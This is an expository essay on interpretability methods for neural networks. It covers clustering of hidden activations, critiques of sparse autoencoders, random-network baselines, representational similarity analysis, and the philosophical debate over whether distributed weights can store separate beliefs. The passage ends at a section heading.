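Linguists sometimes test whether two words belong to the same category by swapping them and asking whether the sentence is still grammatical. The test relies on a speaker's judgement, which a learner who knows no grammar doesn't have. Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, replaced this judgement with counts from a large body of text, grouping words that occurred in similar surroundings.

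They took 40 million words from internet newsgroups and studied the 1,000 most common ones. For each of these, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared in each of the two places before it and the two places after it. This gave every word a list of 600 counts. They compared the lists by rank correlation, which uses only how the counts are ranked by size.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose we count just four words in the position immediately before "dog", "cat" and "run".

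| | the | a | to | will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| cat | 20 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| run | 10 | 5 | 40 | 25 |

The counts for "dog" and "cat" are in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, even though "dog" is more than twice as common. For "run", each of the four words is two places away from its rank for "dog", so the correlation between "run" and "dog" is 1 − 6 · (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/(4 · 15), or −0.6.

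Finch and Chater then built a cluster tree from these similarities. Its branches matched nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions and pronouns, with smaller groups for countries, numbers and computing terms. They set aside a few words with no clear category, such as single letters and "edu", and labelled each branch with the category of most of its words. Under 5% of the remaining words were on a branch with the wrong label. The measure was still rough in places. The nearest neighbours of "south" were "east", "west" and "north", but "war" and "public" came next.

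They also used a small network whose only task was to sort letters into two groups by their neighbouring letters. The groups were exactly the vowels and the consonants. NETtalk's tree had the same division at the top, but this network had no information about pronunciation.

Newsgroup text is very different from Elman's 29 words and sentence templates, so the comparison with his network was indirect. In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chater and Conkey (1992) made a direct comparison by rebuilding Elman's network, training it on sentences from the same grammar and clustering the averaged hidden vectors. Their network predicted less accurately than his, and its tree separated nouns from verbs poorly. Then, without using the network, they calculated from the training sentences the probability of each possible next word after each of the 29 words, and clustered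 the 29 lists of probabilities. The resulting tree was very similar to the network's.

Chater and Conkey got much cleaner clusters when they averaged the hidden vectors by the next word instead of the current word. A matching statistic computed from the sentences themselves again gave similar clusters. Each apparent discovery about the hidden layer could therefore have been made by counting words.

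### Thornton's conclusion and what it leaves open

Thornton argued in 1994 that analyses like Elman's mainly reveal statistical properties of the network's training environment. He compared the word statistics to what the vision scientist David Marr called a type-1 theory, which specifies what a system computes but not how. If such a theory accounts for the cluster tree, the tree gives us no reason to care that a network produced it. Thornton acknowledged that the evidence came from one domain and one type of network. He also thought the result was less worrying if natural categories are themselves based on statistical regularities, because a system that learns the regularities has then learned the categories.

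Thornton was right about the tree as evidence. Anyone with the training sentences can draw it without examining the network, so it doesn't show which of the many possible mechanisms the network has. But the network may still use word classes. Chater and Conkey took their result to mean that the network was successfully sampling a statistic, and the task requires that statistic, because a network that predicts the next word well has to give different predictions after "dog" and after "eat".

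In Elman's design, the current word affects the output only through the hidden layer. If the predictions after nouns differ from those after verbs, the hidden vectors must differ in some way that the output weights respond to. The noun-verb distinction therefore reaches the output, but we don't know whether it does so through the distances that produced the tree or through a few directions that contribute little to those distances.

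A hidden layer also doesn't automatically represent everything in the data. Chater and Conkey trained networks of Elman's type to repeat a random stream of 0s and 1s with a delay of two steps. Three hidden units are enough with suitable weights, but the networks usually did no better than guessing. The training method corrects errors only one step back, so older information tends to survive only if it also helps with the predictions in between. If such a network does retain a statistic, that is some evidence that the statistic was useful during training.

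### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a more general version of the objection against any method that breaks up one layer's activation vectors without looking at what the rest of the network does with them. Their main example was sparse autoencoders. They expect such methods to find "features of the activations", which describe the statistical structure of the vectors as briefly as possible. Understanding the network requires "features of the model", which its own computations use. One way to define these is as the features that give the simplest diagram of causes and effects through the whole network.

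Activations inherit structure from the data, so they can contain patterns that play no role in the network's computation. Apollo's example is a network that receives two numbers, x and y, and computes something from them. Every point in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Suppose the network computes 2x + y and the curve is y = x². An analyst who plots the activations will find a parabola and may think it important, even though the network doesn't use it. If we give the network the point (3, 1), which is off the curve, it returns 7 by the same calculation it uses for points on the curve.

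Real data contain far more relationships than a finite network can learn to use, so we should expect the activations to contain many that the network doesn't use. This goes further than Thornton's argument that the clusters come from structure in the data, because in the parabola example the network also doesn't use that structure.

A sparse autoencoder can also divide up the right structure in the wrong places. Suppose the activation vectors lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An autoencoder with 500 dictionary entries might cover the curve with 500 short segments. The network might use only 100 directions, spaced widely over most of the curve but much more closely on the few stretches that matter to later layers. Both describe the activations well, and the activations alone do not show where the extra detail is needed. Apollo's researchers add that the features an autoencoder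 finds depend heavily on its training data, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those features belong to the network.

An experiment with artificial data suggests that autoencoders can fail to find even the features that make up the activations, before any question of which features a network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated vectors in 100 dimensions without a network, by adding together a few directions at a time from a list of 3,200, so they knew the correct dictionary. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real language models, four designs of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

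In Apollo's third example, a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the entries "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" needs two active entries for each object, while a dictionary with one entry per object needs only one. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few active entries, so it will learn one entry per object and miss colour and shape.

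Sparsity can also favour separate features over combinations. If three features from each of two groups are usually active together, giving each feature its own entry requires 3 + 3 = 6 active entries, while giving each pair across the groups its own entry requires 3 · 3 = 9. The autoencoder would then learn the separate features, even if the later layers used the pairs. In both cases, the result depends on the number of active entries, which may have nothing to do with the readout.

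Finally, a computation can produce by-products that nothing uses. Suppose ten hidden units together approximate x². The outgoing weights use only one direction in the units' ten-dimensional activation space, and the nine directions at right angles to it have no effect on the output. Training an autoencoder on the activations does not favour the direction that affects the output. In a network this small, an analyst can find that direction from the outgoing weights. This becomes much harder when a layer of 40,000 units computes 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups.

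One reply to Apollo is that most of these examples are valid but do little harm. People understand "red square" as easily as "red" and "square", and it can be useful to describe a network at several levels. If we know how the "red square" and "red circle" entries affect later layers, we can work out the effect of red. Apollo's researchers answered that the same argument would justify describing the layer by its individual units. A list of unit activations loses no information, and every feature is some combination of units. If an analyst has to study the later layers to learn which combinations matter, the analyst did not find the model's features by breaking up the activations.

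The reply works for someone who wants to know what information a layer carries, for example to monitor a model for dangerous topics, but it works less well for someone who wants to know what causes the model's behaviour. If later layers respond only to colour, changing a red square to a red circle moves the activation vector from one entry to another without changing the output. "Red square" is then too specific a description of the cause, even though it is accurate and easy to understand. An analyst can merge the two entries, but only after finding that later layers respond to both in the same way.

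All four of Apollo's examples are constructed, so they show that a mismatch can happen, but not how often it does. Apollo's researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Analysing a network that has learned nothing is one way to find out how much of the clustering comes from the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These are transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. A transformer first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer then adds to those numbers.

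Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a version with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance;
- a version randomised in the same way except for its embeddings (and the matching weights at the output), which stayed as trained;
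- a control, which kept the trained weights but received fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

In the control, the same word never has the same vector twice, so an autoencoder should find nothing interpretable.

To score the features, the researchers sampled 100 from each autoencoder and had another language model write an explanation of each from text that activated it. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect judgement.

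For the largest model in the study, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models. The autoencoder also often rebuilt the activation vectors about as accurately for randomised models as for trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

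The features differed more than their scores did. Those in the randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few. One feature in a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model's explanation was that it responded to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which illustrates how easily such explanations can suggest a theme.

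Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is zero if a feature responds to a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. Average entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not increase in this way. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many different tokens and matched their explanations well.

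A random network may have interpretable features partly because multiplying by a weight matrix can preserve sparse structure in the input. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the dictionary but leaves z the same, so the same few entries are active for the same inputs. Language has this kind of sparse structure, since most words are absent from most sentences, and random weights can preserve it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more in transformers.

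Defenders of sparse autoencoders accepted the result but disputed its implications. Contributors to an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that single-token features inflate interpretability scores, because "responds to this word" is the easiest explanation to write and to check. They also noted that Anthropic researchers had tested a one-layer transformer with random weights in 2023. Those researchers found many single-token features and others they could not interpret, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. Heap and colleagues report that the interpretability scores in that study distinguished trained from random networks. They also mention a study on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

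This rebuttal succeeds against the claim that autoencoders find only inherited structure, but Heap and colleagues explicitly did not make that claim, and their own entropy results support the rebuttal. The scores are still poor evidence for anything more abstract than single-token features, because such features can pass the test so easily.

Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the scores by randomising part of the autoencoder and leaving the trained network unchanged. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. In one version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8. These autoencoders had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also did about as well when the researchers edited features to change one fact in the model's answers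 without affecting others.

That restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in another direction learned in training. Fixing the directions completely reduced the share of variation reproduced by one type of autoencoder from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for another from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The learned directions therefore matter, but a dictionary can score well while its directions stay fairly close to their random starting points.

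### Subtracting inherited structure

If random networks show how much structure appears without training, we can use them as a baseline and count only the structure that training adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a careless analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.) The analyst applies the same method to the trained network and to many randomised ones, and scores how well each resulting explanation fits. If k of B randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if none of 99 randomised networks scores as high, the p-value is 0.01.

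Running this test on Elman's clusters would supply the comparison with untrained networks that his study lacked. The result depends partly on how the analyst randomises the network. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, randomised versions that kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix resembled the trained model more closely than the model's actual starting state did. The result also depends on the measure used. Interpretability scores barely separated the largest trained model from its randomised versions, but entropy did separate them.

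Even a perfect comparison with a random network would only separate learned structure from inherited structure, not causes from by-products. Training can create patterns that nothing downstream uses, like the nine idle directions in the network that computes x². These patterns would pass the test because a random network would not have the same ones.

Later layers can use inherited structure. Random and trained transformers both keep the word "tasks" distinct from other words, so subtracting the random baseline would remove that distinction from the list of things the trained network has learned. But the trained network may well depend on the distinction to continue a sentence about tasks, and changing it could change the next word it predicts.

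## Why similar activations need not mean similar computation

Clustering can miss a distinction that a network has learned and uses, as it did with "pint" and "tint" in Bullinaria's network. A smaller example shows more clearly what goes wrong and how to fix it.

Suppose four inputs produce the activation vectors A (0, 0), B (0, 0.2), C (5, 0) and D (5, 0.2), and the network's output is 10 times the second number. The cluster tree joins A with B and C with D at a height of 0.2, the distance between the vectors in each pair, then joins the two pairs at about 5. Cutting the tree anywhere between those heights gives the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}. But the outputs are 0 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D, so grouping the vectors by output gives {A, C} and {B, D}.

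Replacing A with C moves the vector a distance of 5, into the other cluster, but leaves the output at 0. Replacing A with B moves the vector only 0.2, within the same cluster, but raises the output to 2. Replacing A with D also raises the output to 2, but only because the second number changes, since moving between clusters does not itself affect the output.

Suppose a simplified description of these vectors keeps the first unit's exact value and replaces the second unit's value with its average, 0.1. The description reproduces 99.8% of the variance, all of which comes from the first unit, but the output computed from it is 1 for all four inputs.

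This does not contradict Shea's nearness argument, because a weight as large as 10 turns a difference of 0.2 into one of 2.

We can fix the clustering by measuring distance after applying the readout weights. The readout-weighted distance between two vectors h and h′ is ‖W(h − h′)‖, where W is the matrix of outgoing weights. Here W is the single row (0, 10), so differences in the first unit have no effect and differences in the second are multiplied by ten.

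| Pairs | Ordinary distance | Readout-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 0.2 | 2 |
| A and C, B and D | 5.0 | 0 |
| A and D, B and C | 5.0 | 2 |

The new tree joins A with C and B with D at height 0, then joins the two pairs at height 2, so its groups match the outputs.

The repair is exact because the output is a linear function of this layer. In a deeper network, W covers only the step to the next layer, and what W amplifies may have no effect on the layers after that. An analyst can replace W with the slopes of the final output at a given vector, but those slopes differ from one vector to another and are reliable only for small changes. The new tree also comes close to sorting the inputs by their outputs, which is a risk with any grouping defined by effects.

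### Easy and hard features in trained networks

Those four vectors are invented, but trained networks can have a milder form of the same mismatch. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had a separate output for each of two statistically independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs.

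The network computed both outputs from the last hidden layer in the same way, each through its own set of weights. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard feature for about 5%.

When the researchers plotted the vectors along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components), the vectors formed two clean clusters, separated by the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but was at chance on the hard one. The network needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard feature.

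Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the network used what they had found. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the typical hidden vector when the feature was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input. Its answers about the other feature changed only when the multiple was extremely large. Much smaller changes were enough to flip the answer about the hard feature.

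As with the four vectors, a small move can therefore change an answer that a larger move leaves unchanged. But here the large clusters affect the output, because they control the easy answer. An analyst who moves vectors between these clusters will correctly conclude that they influence the network's behaviour, but may not notice that the network is also computing something else.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

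A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods produce different patterns in the hidden layer, so no single pattern accounts for all the variance the feature produces. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs.

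The imbalance also depended on things that have little to do with a feature's role. Features present in 10% of training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, earlier answers generally accounted for more variance near the output.

Easy features don't always dominate the variance, though. In networks fully trained with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam training algorithm, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Variance is therefore an unreliable guide to importance, and we can't correct for this by assuming that simpler features always account for more of it.

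Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because capturing a feature with little variance improves the reconstruction only slightly, even if an output depends on that feature.

### One function, many arrangements

A hidden layer's clusters can also change without any change in what the network computes. In the four-vector example, we can multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 0.02 and the second's by 10, then divide the second unit's outgoing weight by 10 to compensate. The vectors become A (0, 0), B (0, 2), C (0.1, 0) and D (0.1, 2), and the output is now the second number. Every input still produces the same output, but ordinary clustering now gives {A, C} and {B, D}.

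The same change is possible in any network with two layers of weights and no activation function, whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x. If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Each hidden vector h becomes Qh, so the ordinary distance between two hidden vectors h and h′ can change a great deal. Their readout-weighted distance stays the same, because W₂Q⁻¹ · Q(h − h′) = W₂(h − h′).

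Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weight settings with which such a linear network performs a task as well as possible. They found that the hidden vectors can be arranged in almost any way that preserves the information the task requires. In one optimal solution to a task about placing items in a hierarchy, the hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant, and the distances between them do not reflect the hierarchy.

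Braun and colleagues then stepped through the solutions to a task and compared hidden layers by representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between activations in one layer with those in another. The similarity scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Hidden layers can also be similar in networks that compute different functions, as in the earlier example of one noun-verb tree with two different readouts.

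They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on the training set. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce that picture. The network's activations had a task-related arrangement before the adjustment, but it did not need that arrangement to give the same answers.

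In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They found that weight changes that leave the network's function exactly the same affect the hidden layer in three basic ways. These changes can add units whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out, duplicate existing units, or rescale existing units.

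Wider networks allow more such changes. Theiss and colleagues studied networks whose units output zero or their total input, whichever is larger. They proved that, if the network is wide enough, the distances between its activations can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with a reference set of distances, such as one from brain recordings, while its function stays the same. The proof requires that no test input be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed. With ten test inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough.

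### Similar distances from different information

The converse error is to conclude that two networks work alike because the distances between their hidden-layer activations are similar. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks that use different information but are easy to mistake for networks that work alike. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one added pixel whose location indicated the category.

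The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and performing near chance without it. The researchers had chosen the ten pixel locations so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart. On images containing the pixel, the similarity score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixel locations did not match the distances between categories in the first network.

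A network that relied on an added patch matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a normally trained network did. The researchers had again fitted the patch locations to the distances they wanted to reproduce. In a further experiment, they based the locations only on the natural hierarchy of the categories, for example by placing the pixels for animate things near each other. This was enough to match human brain data as well as a normal network did.

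The last experiment makes such coincidences more plausible in ordinary data, because animals may resemble one another in shape, colour and texture at once. Two networks could produce the same tree while using different properties. Dujmović and colleagues did not establish that this had happened in earlier studies, but a high similarity score cannot rule it out. Testing both networks on images without the pixel revealed the difference, so a similarity score is stronger evidence of similar computation when it stays high on inputs that separate the possible cues.

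Similarity scores can mislead even without planted cues. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same pair of hard features could score as less similar to each other than each did to a network trained only on easy features.

### Several circuits reading one layer

Each example so far has had a correct grouping that ordinary clustering could miss. Some interpretability researchers argue that a layer may have no single correct grouping, because different circuits (parts of a network that each do a particular job) can use the same activations differently.

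Suppose one unit records an animal's size and another its furriness, giving the vectors elephant (1, 0), bear (1, 1), mouse (0, 1) and frog (0, 0). One circuit responds only to size, so it treats the elephant and bear alike. Another responds only to furriness, so it treats the bear and mouse alike. A third, which retrieves facts about bears, switches on when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5, so it separates the bear from the other three.

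Each circuit has its own readout-weighted distance and its own grouping. We could separate any two animals that at least one circuit treats differently, but that would put all four in separate groups, and the description would no longer be coarse.

The same thing could happen in a language model with a thousand animals, each a particular combination of fifty attributes. The circuits would read the activations in different bases, or sets of directions. If we describe the layer by its attributes, the circuit for furriness is simple, but the circuit for elephants has fifty inputs. Describing the layer by animals simplifies the elephant circuit but connects the furriness circuit to a thousand entries.

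Putting both sets in one dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The animal entries and the attribute entries each add up to the whole activation vector, so together they add up to twice the vector. Halving every entry corrects the total, but the elephant circuit then appears to get half its input from "elephant" and half from fifty attributes, although it reads only one direction.

Although each animal's vector here is built entirely from attributes, the attributes need not be the basic units for explaining the model's behaviour. A circuit that stores facts about elephants responds to one particular combination of attributes, so that combination is the relevant state when we explain the model's answer to a question about elephants. For a question about allergies, the relevant state may be furriness. We would have to study real models to find out how often they work this way. If they do, we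 have to say which circuit is reading a layer before we can say which clusters it has.

### When training ties geometry to function

The elephant-shaped solutions may be rare in practice, because noise, limited capacity and penalties on large weights can favour arrangements that reflect the task. We can see how by comparing three networks that all compute the function from the first example. The last column gives the sum of the squares of all the hidden activations and readout weights.

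| Version | A, B, C, D | Readout weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0), (0, 0.2), (5, 0), (5, 0.2) | 0 and 10 | 150.1 |
| Rescaled | (0, 0), (0, 2), (0.1, 0), (0.1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 9.0 |
| Lowest cost | (0, 0), (0, 1.19), (0, 0), (0, 1.19) | 0 and 1.68 | 5.7 |

Most of the activation in the original version encodes a distinction that does not affect the output. In the version with the lowest cost, A and C share one point and B and D share another, so the clusters match the outputs exactly.

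Braun and colleagues proved that this quantity determines which linear networks best withstand suitably scaled random noise in their weights. The networks that minimise it all have the same hidden vectors, apart from rotations and reflections, and therefore the same similarities between those vectors. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't single out one arrangement, because networks that compute the same function respond identically to noisy inputs. Good performance on new inputs doesn't either, which further weakens Shea's appeal to generalisation.

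Theiss and colleagues found a similar result for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function can leave only one possible set of similarities between activations, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. This holds only if the network can compute the function without extra units and its features meet an independence condition.

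Real training only approximates such a choice. Weight decay, a common method, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) argue that weight decay contracts the hidden activations while the randomness of training spreads them out. When the two balance, activations should vary most in the directions where a small change most affects the training error. A direction that has no effect should then have no variance, which would rule out the original four-vector layer.

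Their proof assumes that training has settled and that activations and gradients (the slopes of the error) have about the same overall size for every input. In an image classifier, they measured a correlation above 0.7 between the two patterns in the last layers. The match was generally worse in earlier layers and with weaker weight decay, and it was also worse in layers that scan an image for local features.

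The easy and hard features do not fit well with a general rule that more variance means more importance. The hard feature had less variance, yet smaller changes to the activations were enough to change the network's answer about it. Lampinen and colleagues report that such imbalances generally persist with weight decay. An analyst who treats variance as a measure of importance therefore has to check that the two match in the layer under study.

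Limited capacity helps in some cases. A network with no spare units has less room for additions and duplicates, and McClelland's grammar network had one pattern per grammar node only with the minimum number of hidden units. But rescaling is still possible at the minimum width for some activation functions, and Townsend's face networks shared an arrangement only when their hidden layers were larger.

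Agreement between separately trained networks may also reflect how they were trained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear network that reconstructs its inputs, the training procedure determines whether distances between activations agree from one run to the next. Experiments on that model confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that agreement also depends on how noisy the data are and on the number of training examples.

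Clusters and function match most closely in neural collapse. In the last hidden layer of a well-trained classifier, the vectors for each class converge towards a single point, so each cluster corresponds to a class. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that this holds approximately for the best possible solutions of deep ResNets and transformers if training penalises large weights, and that the approximation improves with depth. But these clusters show little more than the class the network predicts. To learn how the network reached that prediction, an analyst has to look at earlier layers, which the collapse of the last layer does not constrain in the same way.

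## What the weights do that clusters leave out

A hidden layer's clusters describe a network only while it is processing inputs. Between inputs, what the network has learned persists in its weights. Around 1990, philosophers based two arguments on this difference. The first is that if every weight helps to store many facts, perhaps no stored fact can be the cause of a particular answer. The second is that two networks with the same clusters may behave alike now but change in different ways as they learn more.

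### Sixteen facts in one set of weights

The argument about memory comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Folk psychology is what philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things released. They did not argue that memory does work this way.

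Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that everyday psychology treats a belief as a separate state that has a meaning and can help to cause behaviour. People can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A person can also hold a belief that supports a conclusion but reach that conclusion through a different belief. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough to convince him the butler is lying, and we normally assume there is a fact about which one he used.

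Older computer models of memory fit this description. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes only that proposition, and we can check which nodes any given question activated.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that does a similar job without such nodes. It judges whether simple statements about animals are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the input units code the animal, and the other eight code what the statement attributes to it.

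| Statement | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |

They trained the network by backpropagation on 16 statements, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two statements outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

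Network A has 68 weights and five biases (constants added to the totals of its hidden and output units). None of these 73 numbers is used for only one statement. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, and "Cats have fur" switches on six of those eight, so most of the weights that carry one statement to the hidden layer also carry the other. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one statement helped cause an answer.

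To make the point more vivid, they trained a Network B on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the extra statement. But unless A and B started with the same weights, much of the difference may have nothing to do with fish eggs, since the versions of NETtalk also ended up with different weights after the same training. A better test would be to train Network A further on the new statement and see how little its weights have to change.

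Ramsey and colleagues considered two places where separate beliefs might be found in a network. One is the hidden layer's activation vector, which might be the belief because each statement has its own vector. The vector for "Dogs have fur" is (21, 75, 73, 12) on their scale. They objected that beliefs last, whereas an activation vector lasts only while its input is present. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. A layer can also have only one activation vector at a time, but a person has many beliefs at once.

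The other candidate is the network's disposition to produce that vector when it receives that statement. This disposition lasts even when the network isn't processing the statement, just as sugar stays soluble while it is dry. But all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues could make no sense of the claim that its disposition towards one statement was active or inactive while it answered a question about another.

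The reply about activation vectors is convincing, but it does little to weaken the case for clusters. A cluster can cause behaviour without being a memory. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the hidden vector still determines the output, and the output may depend only on which region the vector is in. But we need the weights to explain why the network has such a region.

Ramsey and colleagues also claimed that, although any number of networks could store the information that dogs have fur, these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. They called the class "a chaotically disjunctive set". But they had compared weights, and connectionist theory also includes distances between activation vectors. The versions of NETtalk were much alike by that measure, so networks that store the same facts may have something in common that the theory can describe.

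### Removing one fact from shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a network like theirs might store its propositions separately in some way nobody had noticed, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to critics to show that such storage was likely.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, responded to the challenge. They identified its key step as the assumption that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too, and they presented a network that violates this assumption. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network.

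We can see how this is possible in an even simpler network, which is not from the paper. It has four input units and one output unit, and the output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. To store a fact, we add a quarter of its input code to the weights.

| Fact | Input code | Amount added to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Q | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
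| R | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
| All three | | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |

With the combined weights in the last row, the output is 1 for each of the three codes. Every weight helps to store every fact. To make the network forget Q, we subtract Q's row, which changes all four weights and leaves (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The output for Q is now 0 and the outputs for P and R are still 1, so Henry has lost his belief in Q and kept the other two.

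In this network, we can also tell which stored fact produced an answer by working out each row's contribution separately. When the network receives Q's code, Q's row contributes 1. P's row contributes 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25, or 0, and R's row also contributes 0. P therefore plays no part in the answer, even though all the connections that store it are active.

The issue was whether the stored items function separately, so it is no objection that Q's row is a pattern across the whole network rather than a separate part of it. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still be able to erase it alone, and Ramsey and colleagues accepted that a hidden arrangement of that kind would count against their argument.

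A more serious limitation is that the network cannot generalise. The trick works because the three codes are at right angles to each other, so no stored fact affects the output for another. For the same reason, a fourth code at right angles to the rest, (1, −1, −1, 1), gets an output of 0 whatever the network has stored about P, Q and R. Network A could answer the question about cats' legs because the codes for cats and dogs overlap, as do those for legs, paws and fleas. With overlapping codes, removing what the network learned from "Dogs have legs" could easily change its answer about cats. Complete separation is probably too strict a standard anyway. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something.

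The counterexample therefore disproves the general claim that shared weights rule out separate causes. It doesn't show that Network A, or any network that learned its own weights, stores facts separately. Finding that out requires examining each network.

### Causes that are not separate parts

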